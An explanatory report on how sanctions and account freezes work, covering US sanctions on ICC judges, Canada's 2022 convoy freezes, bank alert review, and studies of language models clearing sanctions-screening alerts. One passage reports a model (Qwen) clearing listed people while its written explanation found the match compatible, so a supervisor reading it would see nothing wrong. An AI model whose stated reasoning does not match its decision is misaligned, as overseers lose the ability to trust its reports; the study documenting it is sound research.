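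Albanese, the UN expert, says her cards and bank accounts are closed, she cannot make or receive payments, and she has to borrow money. When a conference organiser or someone else books for her, the booking is cancelled if it carries her name. A friend's credit card therefore only partly solves the problem, because the hotel or airline may screen the guest as well as the payer.

These accounts are consistent, but they come from people who want the sanctions lifted, and they contain few details of which institution closed what on which day. Hohler's "overnight" means that the cancellations were sudden and doesn't establish how soon after the listing they came. The Associated Press reported in May 2025, about three months after Khan's listing, that he had lost his Microsoft email account and that banks in Britain had blocked his accounts. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court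 as a whole.

American law did not require anyone to act that fast. With each batch of listings, OFAC issued a general licence that gave businesses about a month to end their dealings with the people listed. OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2026), for instance, ran from Akane's listing on 18 August to 17 September. An American company could have used those weeks to give her notice and let her download her files. But the licence did not require this, and any payment to her still had to go into a blocked account in the United States. For a company with millions of customers, closing the account the same day costs the least.

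Three different reasons lie behind the closures, and people often run them together.

The first is the legal duty of American companies. Apple, Amazon and PayPal are US persons, so they may not serve a listed judge without a licence. Even here, a company may have done more than the law required. IEEPA, the statute behind the order, exempts books, films and other "informational materials", so an American bookshop might lawfully sell Guillou a finished e-book. Confirming this would take a lawyer, who would cost more than a judge spends on books.

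A judge's credit card may come from a Dutch or French bank, but the payment usually runs over Visa, Mastercard or American Express, which are all American networks. Even a bank that wants to keep her as a customer may therefore be unable to give her a card that works in most shops. Moraes, the Brazilian judge, could at least be offered a card from a domestic network.

No European law requires a European bank to close the target's euro account, and a salary paid in euros from one Dutch account to another need not pass through New York. Realtid's *Stängda konton* relays Al Jazeera's reporting that European banks nevertheless closed accounts and stopped transactions on their own assessment of the risk, for the same reason that Velden's bank in Singapore dropped her. This is over-compliance, which European governments could in principle address. EU law already entitles anyone legally resident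 in the Union to a basic payment account, which a bank may refuse only on limited grounds. A judge in The Hague should therefore be able to keep an account to receive her salary, though the entitlement doesn't guarantee a usable card or a way to send money to Tbilisi.

When OFAC listed the individuals in June 2025, it also issued licences covering certain legal services, emergency medical care, and food and medicine for personal use, according to its *Counter Narcotics Designations; International Criminal Court-related Designations* (2025). The licences are narrow, and the one for emergency treatment does not oblige an insurer to keep anyone's policy. Realtid reports, citing Middle East Eye, that the sanctions affected some judges' health insurance even though they had paid the premiums.

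The sanctions restrict travel and speaking engagements as well as access to banks. The executive order suspends entry to the United States for the court's officials, employees and their immediate families, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump issues executive order sanctioning International Criminal Court (ICC)*. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, cannot speak at American universities even by video, Realtid reports, presumably because her talk or the university's hosting would count as a service.

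### What the licences keep open for the court

On 9 October 2026, OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026) added the court to the sanctions list, with its street address and Dutch VAT number. Very little stopped that day because four general licences came with the listing. The National Law Review sets out their terms.

| Licence | What it permits | When it ends |
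|---|---|---|
| 13 | Running or winding down the court's operations: salaries, rent, utilities, insurance, member states' contributions | 7 April 2027 |
| 14 | Telecommunications, office software, cybersecurity, data storage and cloud services | No date |
| 15 | Processing of pension payments | No date |
| 16 | The detention, health and safety of nine named detainees, including the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte | No date |

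None of these licences authorises dealings with anyone listed individually. An American bank may process the salary of a clerk in Akane's office, but not Akane's. A listed judge who retires can have her pension paid under Licence 15, but only into a blocked account in the United States, where she can't spend it.

*International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026), a Reuters report from 30 November, describes the sanctions on the court as due to take effect on 7 April. Legally, they took effect in October, and the main exemption runs out in April. The difference hardly matters to the court's finance department, but because the sanctions are already in force, officials can cut the court off without making another decision.

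Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls the licence an ultimatum to the member states. This seems fair, since the State Department has tied the licence to their progress on American concerns. Washington wants the court's jurisdiction limited to nationals of member states, according to Reuters. Diplomats told Reuters there were no concrete proposals to amend the court's founding treaty, but states might clarify when the court can step in. One idea was to exempt soldiers on international missions.

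An amendment could not take effect before Licence 13 expires. It needs the approval of two-thirds of the member states and then ratification. According to the news site JusticeInfo, cited by Infokava, a vote could come in December 2027 at the earliest, eight months after the licence expires. So either OFAC extends the licence in return for something less than an amendment, or the court has to operate without the licence.

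The court has been preparing to manage without Licence 14. The licence has no end date, but OFAC can withdraw it at any time, in less time than the court would need to move its files. Infokava reports that the court has replaced Microsoft products with open-source software, parted with a French insurer and given its employees some of their 2026 pay early, while Japan, its largest contributor, brought forward its annual payment. The sanctions had caused some damage well before October. The director of the court's Trust Fund for Victims said that a medical project had been delayed by more than a year because a partner organisation pulled out over the sanctions.

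Banking is harder to replace. Diplomats are discussing an account at the European Central Bank and hope for a solution by mid-February. Common Dreams' *Human Rights Groups Demand EU Protect ICC From 'Financial Strangulation' by Trump* reports that Amnesty International and the International Federation for Human Rights asked for one on 2 December. The ECB's statute allows it to do banking business with international organisations, and OFAC would presumably hesitate to punish the euro area's central bank.

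This would protect the court's money but not necessarily its payments. Suppose the court pays a translator from its ECB account in May 2027. The translator's bank would receive a transfer from a party on the SDN List. Dutch and EU law would not require the bank to refuse it, but the bank might still do so, just as other banks closed the judges' accounts without being required to by Dutch or EU law. The two organisations seem to have recognised this problem, because they also asked for a group of publicly owned banks with little American business to serve listed officials and human rights groups.

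The EU could also extend its blocking statute to these sanctions, as Belgium and the European Parliament have asked. By early December the European Commission had condemned the sanctions but had not activated the statute, according to Common Dreams. It might not help much, since it did little to keep European companies in Iran, though banks have less reason to worry about their reputation when serving a court in The Hague than when doing business with Iran.

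As of early December, all 13 court officials were still listed. The Jerusalem Post's *US imposes sanctions on ICC President Tomoko Akane* reports that three judges sued in June 2026. The court has not visibly changed course. Duterte's trial opened on 30 November, and the warrants for Israeli leaders stand. It is harder to know whether judges who have not yet been listed now hesitate over cases, because they would not announce it.

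### Ottawa, February 2022

Canada's freezes lasted about a week. From late January 2022, truck drivers and other opponents of vaccine mandates and pandemic rules filled the streets around Parliament in Ottawa, while related blockades closed several border crossings. On 14 February the government declared a public order emergency under the Emergencies Act, a 1988 law that no government had used before. The next day it issued the Emergency Economic Measures Order.

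The order defined a "designated person" as anyone taking part, directly or indirectly, in the assemblies that the government had banned, but it named no one. It told banks, credit unions, insurers, payment companies and crowdfunding platforms to stop dealing with such people. Each institution had to determine "on a continuing basis" whether it held a designated person's property, and report what it found to the police or the intelligence service. Canadian banks knew this wording because the Criminal Code already imposes the same continuing duty for the property of listed terrorist groups, so they had the staff and software to comply.

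Banks could not tell from their accounts who was parked outside Parliament. The order allowed government bodies to share information with them, and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force, passed on the names of organisers and of people whose trucks were in the blockade. In effect, police officers controlled the list. No minister had to sign a listing, and no judge had to approve a freeze. Because the list was not published, a protester might learn of a freeze only when a card failed at a petrol station.

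On 17 February, two days after the order, the finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, said that banks had already frozen accounts. On 22 February one of her officials told a parliamentary committee that banks had frozen up to 210 accounts holding about C$7.8 million, and had begun to release them the day before. The government revoked the emergency on 23 February. A public inquiry later put the total at about 280 accounts and C$8 million.

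At the time, the RCMP reported 206 frozen accounts and other financial products, based on information about 56 people, companies and vehicles. That is nearly four for each, as one would expect when a bank freezes a driver's current account, savings, credit card and business account together. The C$8 million total may include a payment processor's account that the RCMP said held C$3.8 million. If it does, the other accounts held about C$15,000 on average, roughly what a household might have in savings or a small haulage firm might keep as working money.

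Rumours that banks had frozen people's accounts over small donations were exaggerated, and the RCMP said it had not given banks a list of donors. But the order did cover people who provided money for the banned assemblies after it came into force, so a donor who read it had some reason to worry.

### Was it justified?

Freeland argued that freezing accounts gave protesters a reason to go home without anyone using force against them, since they could regain access by leaving. The blockades had also been expensive. For nearly a week, protesters had closed the Ambassador Bridge between Windsor and Detroit, which normally carries about a quarter of the trade in goods between Canada and the United States.

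Critics, led by the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, answered that police could have cleared the streets under ordinary law. Police had reopened the Ambassador Bridge on 13 February, the day before the emergency was declared. Governments could also freeze money without bypassing the courts. On 10 February, at the province's request, an Ontario court froze donations to the convoy on the crowdfunding site GiveSendGo, within days of the money coming in. GiveSendGo, an American company, replied that Canada had no jurisdiction over it.

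However, the court order covered a pool of donations, not the personal accounts of several dozen drivers. Covering those accounts through the courts would have taken more work, though a few judges might have been able to handle 56 names.

The Public Order Emergency Commission, the inquiry the Act requires after every emergency, reported in February 2023. Its head, the judge Paul Rouleau, concluded with some reluctance that the government had met the legal threshold, and wrote that reasonable people could disagree. He thought the freezes had mostly been appropriate and had helped discourage people from staying. His main criticism of the freezes was that the government gave people who had stopped taking part no clear way to get their accounts released.

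It is difficult to say whether the freezes shortened the protest, because they coincided with a large police operation that cleared central Ottawa between 18 and 20 February and arrested nearly 200 people. Some drivers probably left because of the freezes, but those who stayed until the operation left because of the police.

The courts judged the government more harshly than the inquiry had. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that declaring the emergency had been unreasonable and beyond the government's powers, though he acknowledged that he might well have supported it had he been in the cabinet at the time. He also found that the economic order breached the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms' protection against unreasonable search and seizure, because it made banks hand over customers' financial information and freeze accounts without requiring the police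 to meet any objective standard first. He was also troubled by the freezing of joint accounts. If a driver protesting in Ottawa shares an account with his wife in Sudbury, freezing it can leave her unable to buy groceries even though she took no part in the blockade.

The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal in January 2026, almost four years after the accounts were unfrozen. It held that the protests, though disruptive, had fallen well short of a threat to national security.

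The government has a reasonable case that freezing someone's account for a week does less harm than hitting them with a baton. It has a much weaker case for omitting safeguards. Requiring police to have reasonable grounds, exempting household expenses and providing a telephone number for complaints would have taken perhaps a day. The order also gave banks an incentive to freeze too many accounts, because it protected them from lawsuits if they froze an account in good faith but not if they left a suspected protester's account open.

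### The two cases side by side

| | Court officials | Canadian protesters |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the names | The Secretary of State, after consulting two colleagues | Police, under an order made by the cabinet |
| How the names reached institutions | A public list that anyone can download | Police messages to banks, with no public list |
| How soon accounts closed | Some "overnight", according to a judge; exact dates mostly unknown | First freezes within two days of the order |
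| What else stopped | Cards, online services, travel bookings, some health cover, entry to the United States | Mainly banking and credit cards; the order also let insurers suspend cover on vehicles |
| What stayed open | Certain legal services, emergency care; for the court, operations until April 2027 | Cash, and accounts that no bank had linked to the protest |
| How it ended | Still in force in December 2026 | Banks began releasing accounts after about a week; courts later ruled the emergency unlawful |

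Canada's freeze was shorter but probably harsher while it lasted. A Canadian driver's bank had a legal duty to freeze all of his money, at home and in his own currency. A listed judge in The Hague may still have a euro account if she finds a bank willing to keep her as a customer. But she has lost access to nearly everything that runs through an American company, which in 2026 includes most payment cards and much of what people do on a phone.

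The Canadian case is also better evidence of how easily a government can build a new list. The United States has kept the SDN List for decades, whereas Canada had never used the Emergencies Act, had no list of protesters and gave the banks almost no notice. Yet the banks froze accounts in two days because they already knew how to search for a name and block a customer, and needed only a legal order and a few dozen names. The small number may have helped. Police could compile 56 entries from number plates and public statements, but a list of everyone who sympathised with the convoy would have needed much more investigation.

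The two groups faced very different conditions for release. A driver in Ottawa could take his truck home, although nobody had told him how to prove to his bank that he had. Lordkipanidze cannot withdraw a vote he cast in December 2025, and he does not control the 125 governments to which the State Department addressed its conditions for the court.

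## How much human work does enforcement still need, and what is AI replacing?

No officer had to visit the judges in The Hague to close their accounts, and Canadian police did not have to find the protesters' money themselves. Banks still employ many people to decide whether "M Velden" is the Marta Velden on the list, but the system can largely enforce sanctions without their consent. They mostly release the payments of innocent customers, and a listed person's payment usually stays blocked if they do nothing.

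### Who deals with an alert?

Job titles vary, but large banks commonly divide the work between first-level analysts, second-level investigators and sanctions officers. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) describes the first-level analyst checking whether the customer's date of birth conflicts with every date on the list entry, and whether the name is different or just a variant spelling. If the customer, Marta Selden, is twenty years older than the listed Velden, the check takes a moment. If the payment shows only "M Velden" and no date of birth, the analyst passes the alert to an investigator, who can ask for a passport or look into who owns a company.

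A sanctions officer, who is senior to the analysts, writes the policy they follow, settles the hardest cases and deals with the authorities. She also advises on customers the bank could lawfully keep but might prefer to drop.

Almost all alerts are false, though the available figures come from weak sources. Lecture slides by Osterrieder (2026) put the share of false alerts at 95 to 99 percent, and a vendor claims in FF News that it is above 99.6 percent. One alert in 20 concerns a listed person if the share is 95 percent, but only one in 250 if it is 99.6 percent.

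At an ordinary bank, the share of alerts that are false may be even higher than 99.6 percent. Most of the firms that reported repeat screening to the FCA had found no customer on a sanctions list in years, so unless they missed someone, every customer alert their staff reviewed in that time was false.

There seems to be no reliable public count of the people who do this work, and one would be hard to make because many of them also review money-laundering alerts. If 5 to 15 percent of payments trigger alerts, as the same vendor claims, a bank that screens 100,000 payments a day would get 5,000 to 15,000 alerts. At five minutes each, the bank would need about 60 to 180 analysts working seven-hour days. The five minutes is a guess, and a well-tuned system should raise far fewer alerts, but this rough estimate shows why banks want to automate the first level before anything else.

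### What happens if nobody reviews the alerts?

A payment that triggers an alert stays on hold until someone releases it, but not every bank also blocks a customer's account during a review. If no reviewer is available, the effect on Velden and Selden therefore depends partly on the bank.

| What the bank does | Velden, who is listed | Selden, who is not |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the payment, and a reviewer decides correctly | The bank freezes the money | The payment goes through |
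| Holds the payment, and nobody reviews it | The payment does not move | The payment does not move |
| Leaves the account open, and nobody reviews the alert | She can keep using it | She can keep using it |

In the second row, the bank needs human work to let a payment through but not to stop one. Suppose the bank's analysts go on strike for a week. The software holds 1,000 payments a day, of which four involve a listed person, as the vendor's 99.6 percent figure would imply. After five working days, the bank is still holding all 5,000 payments, including 4,980 that do not involve a listed person.

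The analysts would still have some power as a group, because no bank can hold thousands of customers' payments for long. Management would have to settle the strike, hire replacements or make the software less sensitive. Raising the alert threshold from 85 to 95 would let "M Velden" through. But the strike would work by inconveniencing everyone else, and the analysts couldn't direct it at one listing they thought unjust.

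The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common standards for the EU's bank supervisors, requires banks, among other things, to have a system that can suspend transactions automatically and enough staff to review alerts promptly, according to AML Analytics' *EBA Guidelines on restrictive measures*. These requirements come from two sets of guidelines on sanctions compliance that have applied since 30 December 2025, according to JD Supra's *EU Final Guidance on Implementation of EU And National Sanctions*. When a bank confirms a match, it must freeze the transaction immediately and report it without delay, according to Vixio's *EBA Unveils Final Guidelines To Strengthen EU Sanctions Compliance*.

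A person therefore usually still confirms a match before a hold becomes a legal freeze. The difference matters mainly for the bank's report to the authorities, since Velden cannot pay her supplier under either a hold or a freeze.

The guidelines also require the board or its equivalent to assess, at least once a year, whether the bank has suitable people and technology for sanctions work, according to the law firm Hengeler Mueller (2024). A bank that dismissed all its reviewers and let held payments pile up would presumably fail this assessment, even if it stopped every listed person its software flagged.

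### Can an analyst refuse to enforce a true match?

Suppose an analyst in New York thinks that OFAC was wrong to list Velden. If he refuses to work on the alert or resigns, her payment stays on hold and a colleague takes over. To help her, he has to record that the customer is not the listed woman, although he knows she is.

Knowingly letting a prohibited payment through is far riskier than refusing to do a task. An American who does so commits a wilful violation of IEEPA, a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. He also exposes his bank to a civil penalty, and examiners may check his decision.

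A false clearance might still help Velden if she needed only that one bank. Many screening systems stop repeating an alert once an analyst has cleared it, so her account could stay open for a long time. Her $200,000 payment to Istanbul is less likely to get through, because four banks may screen it separately. Even if one analyst in ten were willing to take the risk, and each decided independently, all four would clear the payment only once in 10,000 times.

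Delay is safer for the analyst, but it helps Velden only if her bank leaves accounts open during the review. In that case, an analyst who reviews her alert last might give her a few days to withdraw money. The delay wouldn't necessarily look suspicious, since many firms take several days to close an alert.

The people with the most room to refuse are those who decide what a bank does when the law does not require a freeze. A sanctions officer at a Dutch bank, for example, can recommend keeping a listed judge's euro account open. She may have to persuade nervous managers, but she doesn't have to lie. Over-compliance depends on the consent of people like her much more than a legally required freeze depends on an analyst's consent.

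### Can AI tell similar names apart?

Conventional software compares spellings, so it scored Marta Selden as closer to the listed name than "M Velden". Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, can also use what they have learned about names. They may recognise that "Ltd" and "Limited" mean the same thing, or that two similar-looking addresses are in different streets.

Allen and Hatfield gave large language models (LLMs) the same organisation names and addresses as the conventional methods, and asked for a score from 0 to 100. They compared the results with the best conventional system they could find, which cleaned up the text and then combined several matching methods. Averaged over alert thresholds from 80 to 95, the LLMs produced 92 percent fewer false positives than that system and found 11 percent more of the true matches. Smaller models from the same families produced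 80 percent fewer false positives than the conventional system and found as many true matches as the larger models.

The choice of threshold also mattered less with the models than with conventional software. Most of the models' scores were close to 0 or 100, so raising the threshold from 80 to 95 changed little.

These results probably overstate what a bank would gain. GPT-4o, a language model, helped write the plausible variants and deceptive lookalikes, and Allen and Hatfield checked its work. They did not test GPT-4o itself, but machine-written variants may still be tidier than the errors in real records. The test also did not cover personal names. Half of its pairs were true matches, whereas a bank may review thousands of alerts for each true match.

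A larger test used real records from OpenSanctions, which combines sanctions lists and other public records into one database. Its analysts decide whether two records describe the same person or organisation. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) released 755,540 pairs judged this way, from 293 sources, and used samples to compare LLMs with the rule-based matcher that OpenSanctions had been using.

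The overall score, F1, combines the share of claimed matches that are correct with the share of true matches found. The rule-based matcher scored 91.3 percent and GPT-4o, the best of the models, scored 99.0 percent. The gap is more impressive than it looks, because a program that called every pair a match would score 87.0 percent. Most of the pairs are true matches, including about a third that OpenSanctions had joined automatically.

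The errors themselves are more informative than the overall score.

| Out of every 10,000 pairs | Different records wrongly matched | True matches missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher | 1,410 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 | 610 |

OpenSanctions had set its matcher to catch nearly everything and relied on analysts to remove the errors. GPT-4o would have saved them most of this work while missing slightly more true matches. Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, made even fewer wrong matches but missed about 8 percent of the true ones. The models, instructed to look for conflicts between records, sometimes treated a date that was off by one as proof that the records described different people. They also had trouble with names written in different scripts.

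Better matching can protect innocent people as well as catch listed ones. Smith and colleagues describe two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who share a name and a province. The rule-based matcher gave them a score of 0.98 out of 1, although their national identity numbers and fathers' names differ. Both men are listed, so confusing them would not block anyone new. But if one of them were an ordinary bank customer, software that ignored the identity numbers could repeatedly hold his payments.

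### Can AI clear alerts under a bank's policy?

An analyst has to match two records and also follow the bank's policy, which may forbid clearing an alert just because a nationality differs or someone mistyped a birthday. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, tested three open models on this task. A bank can run open models on its own computers, which matters in Turkey because the law requires banks to keep their main information systems in the country.

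Huyut took 7,103 entries for people on the British and EU lists and invented 12,200 bank customers. Of these, 1,200 were listed people, some with Turkish spellings, typing errors or slightly wrong dates of birth. The other 11,000 were not on the lists, but many had the same name as a listed person or a similar one. Conventional matching and a second method, which compares a language model's numerical representations of names, raised 7,383 alerts. For each alert, the models received the policy, the customer's details and the full list entry, then either cleared the alert or sent it to second-level review.

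The comparison was a simple rule that cleared an alert only if the dates of birth conflicted. The figures below cover the 5,823 alerts from conventional matching alone. The count of listed people missed excludes a group of faulty test records.

| Method | Listed people wrongly cleared, out of 1,097 | Innocent customers sent to the second level, per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|
| No first-level review | 0 | 135.5 |
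| Date rule | 0 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 24 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 0.6 |

Gemma sent 98 percent fewer innocent customers to the second level than the date rule did. It could recognise that two people with the same birthday had different surnames, which a date rule cannot do. But the three models cleared about 1.5 to 2.2 percent of the listed people who should have gone to an investigator.

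Before running the experiment, Huyut registered a test of whether the models were safe enough. A model would pass if the data showed with reasonable confidence that its miss rate for listed people was at most two percentage points higher than the rule's. All three models passed. Huyut then noticed that the rule had missed 1.8 percent of the listed people, although it should have missed none.

The cause was an error in the program that generated the fictional customers. It was supposed to make some listed people's birth dates slightly wrong, for example by changing one digit of the day. When the result was not a usable date, the program set the day to the 18th, so a person born on the 30th could be given a birth date twelve days too early. Under the policy this was a real conflict, so the rule correctly cleared the alert, but the scoring counted it as a miss. The error affected 21 people.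 Once Huyut removed them, the rule missed nobody and every model failed the test.

Failing the test means the data did not show that the models were safe enough, which is weaker than showing that they are unsafe. The comparison also favors the rule, which looks only at birthdays, because after the correction no listed person in the test had a birthday that conflicted with the list. The rule therefore could not miss anyone. Real bank records sometimes contain badly wrong dates, and the rule would clear listed people with such records.

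The models failed for different reasons. DeepSeek mostly treated small date errors as conflicts, which the policy prohibited. Gemma mostly treated reordered or misspelled names as different names. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen judged that the name and date were compatible but cleared the alert anyway, so a supervisor who read only Qwen's explanation would have found nothing wrong.

Huyut suggests having an ordinary program compare the dates and a model judge only the names, with a check that the model's decision matches its reasoning. He did not test this combination. It would probably remove most of DeepSeek's and Qwen's errors, but Gemma's mistakes about names would need human review.

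Conventional matching missed far more people than the models did. It raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200 listed people, so neither an analyst nor a model reviewing alerts could have corrected those misses. It found only 69 percent of those whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings, and adding the second matching method raised this to 74 percent.

None of the three studies measured how often human analysts make mistakes, so they do not show whether AI is better or worse than the people it would replace. Huyut compared models with simpler software, as did Allen and Hatfield, while Smith and colleagues treated the analysts' decisions as correct. But an analyst who has reviewed a hundred false alerts in a row could easily miss a true one. All three studies also used models that were smaller or older than the best available in late 2026, and Huyut turned off the models' extended reasoning, so current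 systems could probably do better.

### Which jobs can AI take over?

LLMs are too slow for the first search through a bank's customers. In Allen and Hatfield's test, an LLM took about 0.45 seconds per comparison, more than 10,000 times as long as conventional matching. An LLM making one comparison at a time would need over 36 days to check two new names against 3.5 million customers, while conventional software would need about two minutes. A bank could run many comparisons at once, but it would still pay to check millions of obvious non-matches.

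Allen and Hatfield therefore tried a combination. Their system accepted exact matches at once, then ran a conventional comparison. It rejected pairs that scored below 45, accepted those above 98 and sent only the rest to the language model. The combined system cut the total time by 45 percent and was just as accurate. Allen and Hatfield expect banks to need this kind of arrangement for payments, and to have more freedom to use language models when opening accounts or making loans.

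Reviewing alerts is a much smaller job than searching the customer base. At five minutes each, Starling's 48,000 alerts would take one analyst 4,000 hours, or more than two working years. Huyut's models handled twelve alerts at a time and typically took 1.4 to 9.4 seconds on each, so they could review all 48,000 in roughly two to ten hours.

AI models that clear alerts could remove the limit that banks ran into in 2022. In the earlier example, a bank got 300 alerts a day but its staff could review only 120. If a model correctly cleared 70 percent of the alerts, 90 a day would remain, and staff could review them all. Innocent customers would get their payments sooner. Governments could also list many more names at once without overloading the banks, and a strike by analysts would do less damage.

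Some of the remaining work is harder to automate. Someone has to decide whether an oligarch still controls the company he gave to his wife, apply for a licence, or make sure a marker on an account blocks the card. Investigators might use AI for parts of this, but the three studies tested only the matching of names and records.

Automation could also make banks' mistakes more alike. Suppose four banks each miss 2 percent of listed people, for unrelated reasons. A listed person's payment that all four screen would get past them about once in six million times. If all four used the same model with the same instructions and data, they might miss the same people, and the figure could be as high as one in 50. Similarly, a model that wrongly matches an innocent customer at one bank may do so at the others, whereas a human reviewer at the next bank might look more carefully. The different failures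 in Huyut's test suggest that banks could avoid some of these shared mistakes by using different models.

### What have banks deployed?

Public evidence comes mostly from companies that sell screening software. One of them, Alessa, published early survey results in *First Look*, in which 41 percent of 149 respondents said they already used AI or machine learning. The respondents may have been unusually interested in the subject, and "AI or machine learning" can mean anything from a statistical model that ranks alerts to an LLM that closes them. The EBA's guidelines recommend "advanced algorithms", which Vixio illustrates with fuzzy matching, a technique banks have used for many years.

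Research papers offer somewhat better evidence that LLMs are in real use. Huyut cites studies of systems that process identity documents, screen customers' names and match names in identity records. One system, ARIA, decides whether watchlist hits are real, and its study reports how often it makes each kind of mistake. But all these studies use private data, so outsiders can't check the results or tell how much authority each system has.

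Many British firms still need days to close an alert, which suggests that people were making most decisions about which accounts to freeze under sanctions in 2026. The Florence School of Banking and Finance, part of the European University Institute, argues that AI systems now largely determine which accounts banks freeze, rather than merely assisting people. That may be true of fraud and money-laundering checks, where a model can determine who counts as suspicious, but it seems overstated for sanctions, because the software only looks for names that officials have chosen.

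Banks have good reason to be cautious, because a model that wrongly sends Selden's alert to an investigator wastes only a few minutes of work, but if it wrongly clears Velden, the bank may owe a penalty and have to explain to OFAC why a machine made the decision. The safest way to start is to let a model recommend decisions or rank the alerts while an analyst still closes them. This saves less labour, but it lets the bank compare the model with its staff before relying on it.

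### What will "meaningful human intervention" require?

From 10 July 2027, the EU's new anti-money-laundering law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, will limit how far banks can automate decisions about customers. Article 76(5) allows banks to make decisions using automated systems or AI, but requires "meaningful human intervention" in decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, or to make the checks on a customer stricter or lighter (EUR-Lex). The customer may also ask for an explanation of the decision and challenge it.

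If software confuses Selden with Velden when she applies for an account in Frankfurt, the bank may not let the software alone reject her. A person has to check whether the match is correct, and if the bank turns Selden down, she can ask why. Article 18 forbids banks to outsource the decision to take on a customer, including to a software vendor, and leaves them fully liable for the work they do outsource.

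The rule appears to cover over-compliance too. If a Dutch bank's software recommends closing a judge's account because the judge is on the American list, a person has to be involved, since the bank is deciding whether to keep a customer. That person may still agree with the software. The article requires the bank to explain its decision, but not to keep the judge as a customer.

A held payment is a less certain case. An "occasional transaction" is a one-off transaction with someone who has no continuing relationship with the bank. If Selden already has an account and the software holds her transfer for three days, the bank has neither refused an occasional transaction nor ended the relationship. Article 76(5) might therefore not require anyone to intervene, although the EBA's guidelines on prompt review should help her.

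It is also unclear whether the rule applies when a model clears an alert. Huyut notes that if clearing an alert counts as a decision about the customer, a model that sends fewer alerts to people reduces human intervention in those decisions. He recommends that people check a sample of the cleared cases, because the model could clear a listed person by mistake. But a random sample would rarely catch this. If a model clears 10,000 alerts and one of them is for a listed person, checking 500 gives a 5 percent chance of finding the mistake. Planting fictitious customers with listed names would test the model much more efficiently.

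Article 76(5) does not define "meaningful". An analyst who must approve 400 recommendations in a seven-hour day has about a minute for each and will probably accept nearly all of them. The Florence School warns that human oversight could become a checklist that preserves the appearance of control without making anyone responsible for the result. A bank could guard against this by giving reviewers enough time, letting them overrule the software without special permission, and recording how often they do.

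Even generous safeguards of this kind would do little for someone whom the EU has correctly identified and listed. The duty to freeze her money comes from the EU's sanctions regulations. Article 26(4) requires banks to check their customers whenever there is a new designation, but this check does not replace the duty to apply the sanctions. Article 76(5) also does not list asset freezes among the decisions that require human intervention. The most natural reading is that a bank may freeze a true match's assets automatically, though courts have not yet had a chance to interpret the article.

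If a bank asks a person to review the match, the reviewer can check only whether the customer is the person on the list. If he finds that the software has confused Selden with Velden, he can release Selden's money. If the customer is Velden, he has to freeze her account even if the EU listed her for something she did not do. She has to dispute the listing with the governments that listed her, because the bank has no authority to settle it.

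## What can prevent, correct or reverse a listing?

If OFAC was wrong to list Marta Velden, only officials or a court can correct the mistake. A few safeguards apply before OFAC publishes her name, but most start only after banks have frozen her accounts, and these take at least weeks and often years.

### Before OFAC publishes the name

In the United States, the earliest limit on listing is in the statute. A national emergency under IEEPA lapses after a year unless the President renews it, and Congress can vote to end it sooner. But the President can veto that vote, so ending an emergency against his wishes takes two-thirds of both houses. Presidents routinely renew emergencies, and the first one over Iran has been in place since 1979.

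The government lawyers who review OFAC's file on a person can stop a weak case. Outsiders never hear about the cases they stop, so it is very hard to judge how well this review works, except when it fails.

Any of the 27 EU governments can veto a listing, but a government is more likely to do so because of its own interests than because it doubts the evidence. Hungary, for example, blocked the listing of the head of the Russian Orthodox Church. The veto would do little to protect a commodities trader whom no government cares about.

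The prospect of a lawsuit probably helps Velden more. The EU may have to show a judge why it listed someone, and governments dislike disclosing intelligence, so the EU relies heavily on press articles and company records in its evidence files. Velden can at least read and answer these.

### Licences and mistaken identity

Once OFAC has listed Velden, a licence is usually the quickest relief, though it leaves her on the list. She would need one to pay an American lawyer from her New York account. Applicants may ask to present their case in person, but OFAC warns in its 2024 Federal Register rule that it rarely grants such requests.

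Marta Selden has a different problem, because she isn't on the list. If her bank mistakes her for Velden, blocks the money and reports it to OFAC, the bank needs OFAC's authorisation to release it. The bank emails OFAC the payment details, an explanation of the mistake and, where it has one, a copy of her identity document. OFAC then decides whether to order the release.

The 2024 rule extended this procedure to typing errors but restricted it to whoever blocked the property, so Selden can no longer use it herself. If her bank won't admit its mistake or neglects to ask, she has to apply for a licence instead. The rule sets no deadline for OFAC to answer in either case.

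### Asking OFAC to think again

Velden's own remedy is to email OFAC a delisting petition. She can argue that OFAC had too little basis to list her or that circumstances have changed. She can also offer to change her circumstances, for example by resigning from a company's board. OFAC, which listed her, also decides the petition. It may ask her for more information and may refuse to meet her. It must eventually send a written decision, but again there is no deadline.

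The case of Alessandro Bazzoni, who ran a restaurant and pizzeria in Verona, Italy, shows what can happen when a listing is an obvious mistake. The case involved two other men with the same name. One lived in Lugano, Switzerland, and OFAC accused him of helping Venezuela's state oil company, which was under American sanctions. The other had a small graphic design business in Porto Torres, Sardinia.

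In a decision dated 15 January 2021, OFAC listed the Lugano Bazzoni and several companies. It said he owned or controlled two of the companies, AMG in Verona and SerigraphicLab in Porto Torres, but they belonged to the other two men. The BBC's *Italian restaurant owner wrongly targeted by US sanctions* reports that the announcement came on 19 January, the Trump administration's last full day in office.

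The mistake was in OFAC's research, so better screening software could not have prevented it. OFAC's entries gave the two companies' real addresses and tax numbers, so a bank that froze their accounts had matched them correctly. Checking each company's owner and his date of birth would probably have exposed the mistake. The mistaken-identity procedure would not have helped either man, because the listed companies really were theirs.

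The Verona owner learned at his local branch of Banca Popolare dell'Emilia Romagna that the American government had blocked his account, according to The Drinks Business' *Italian restaurant targeted by US sanctions in case of mistaken identity*. Williams, an editor at a professional association for sanctions specialists, quotes him reminding the bank's director that it was 1 February, not 1 April. If he remembered the date correctly, he found out 13 days after the announcement.

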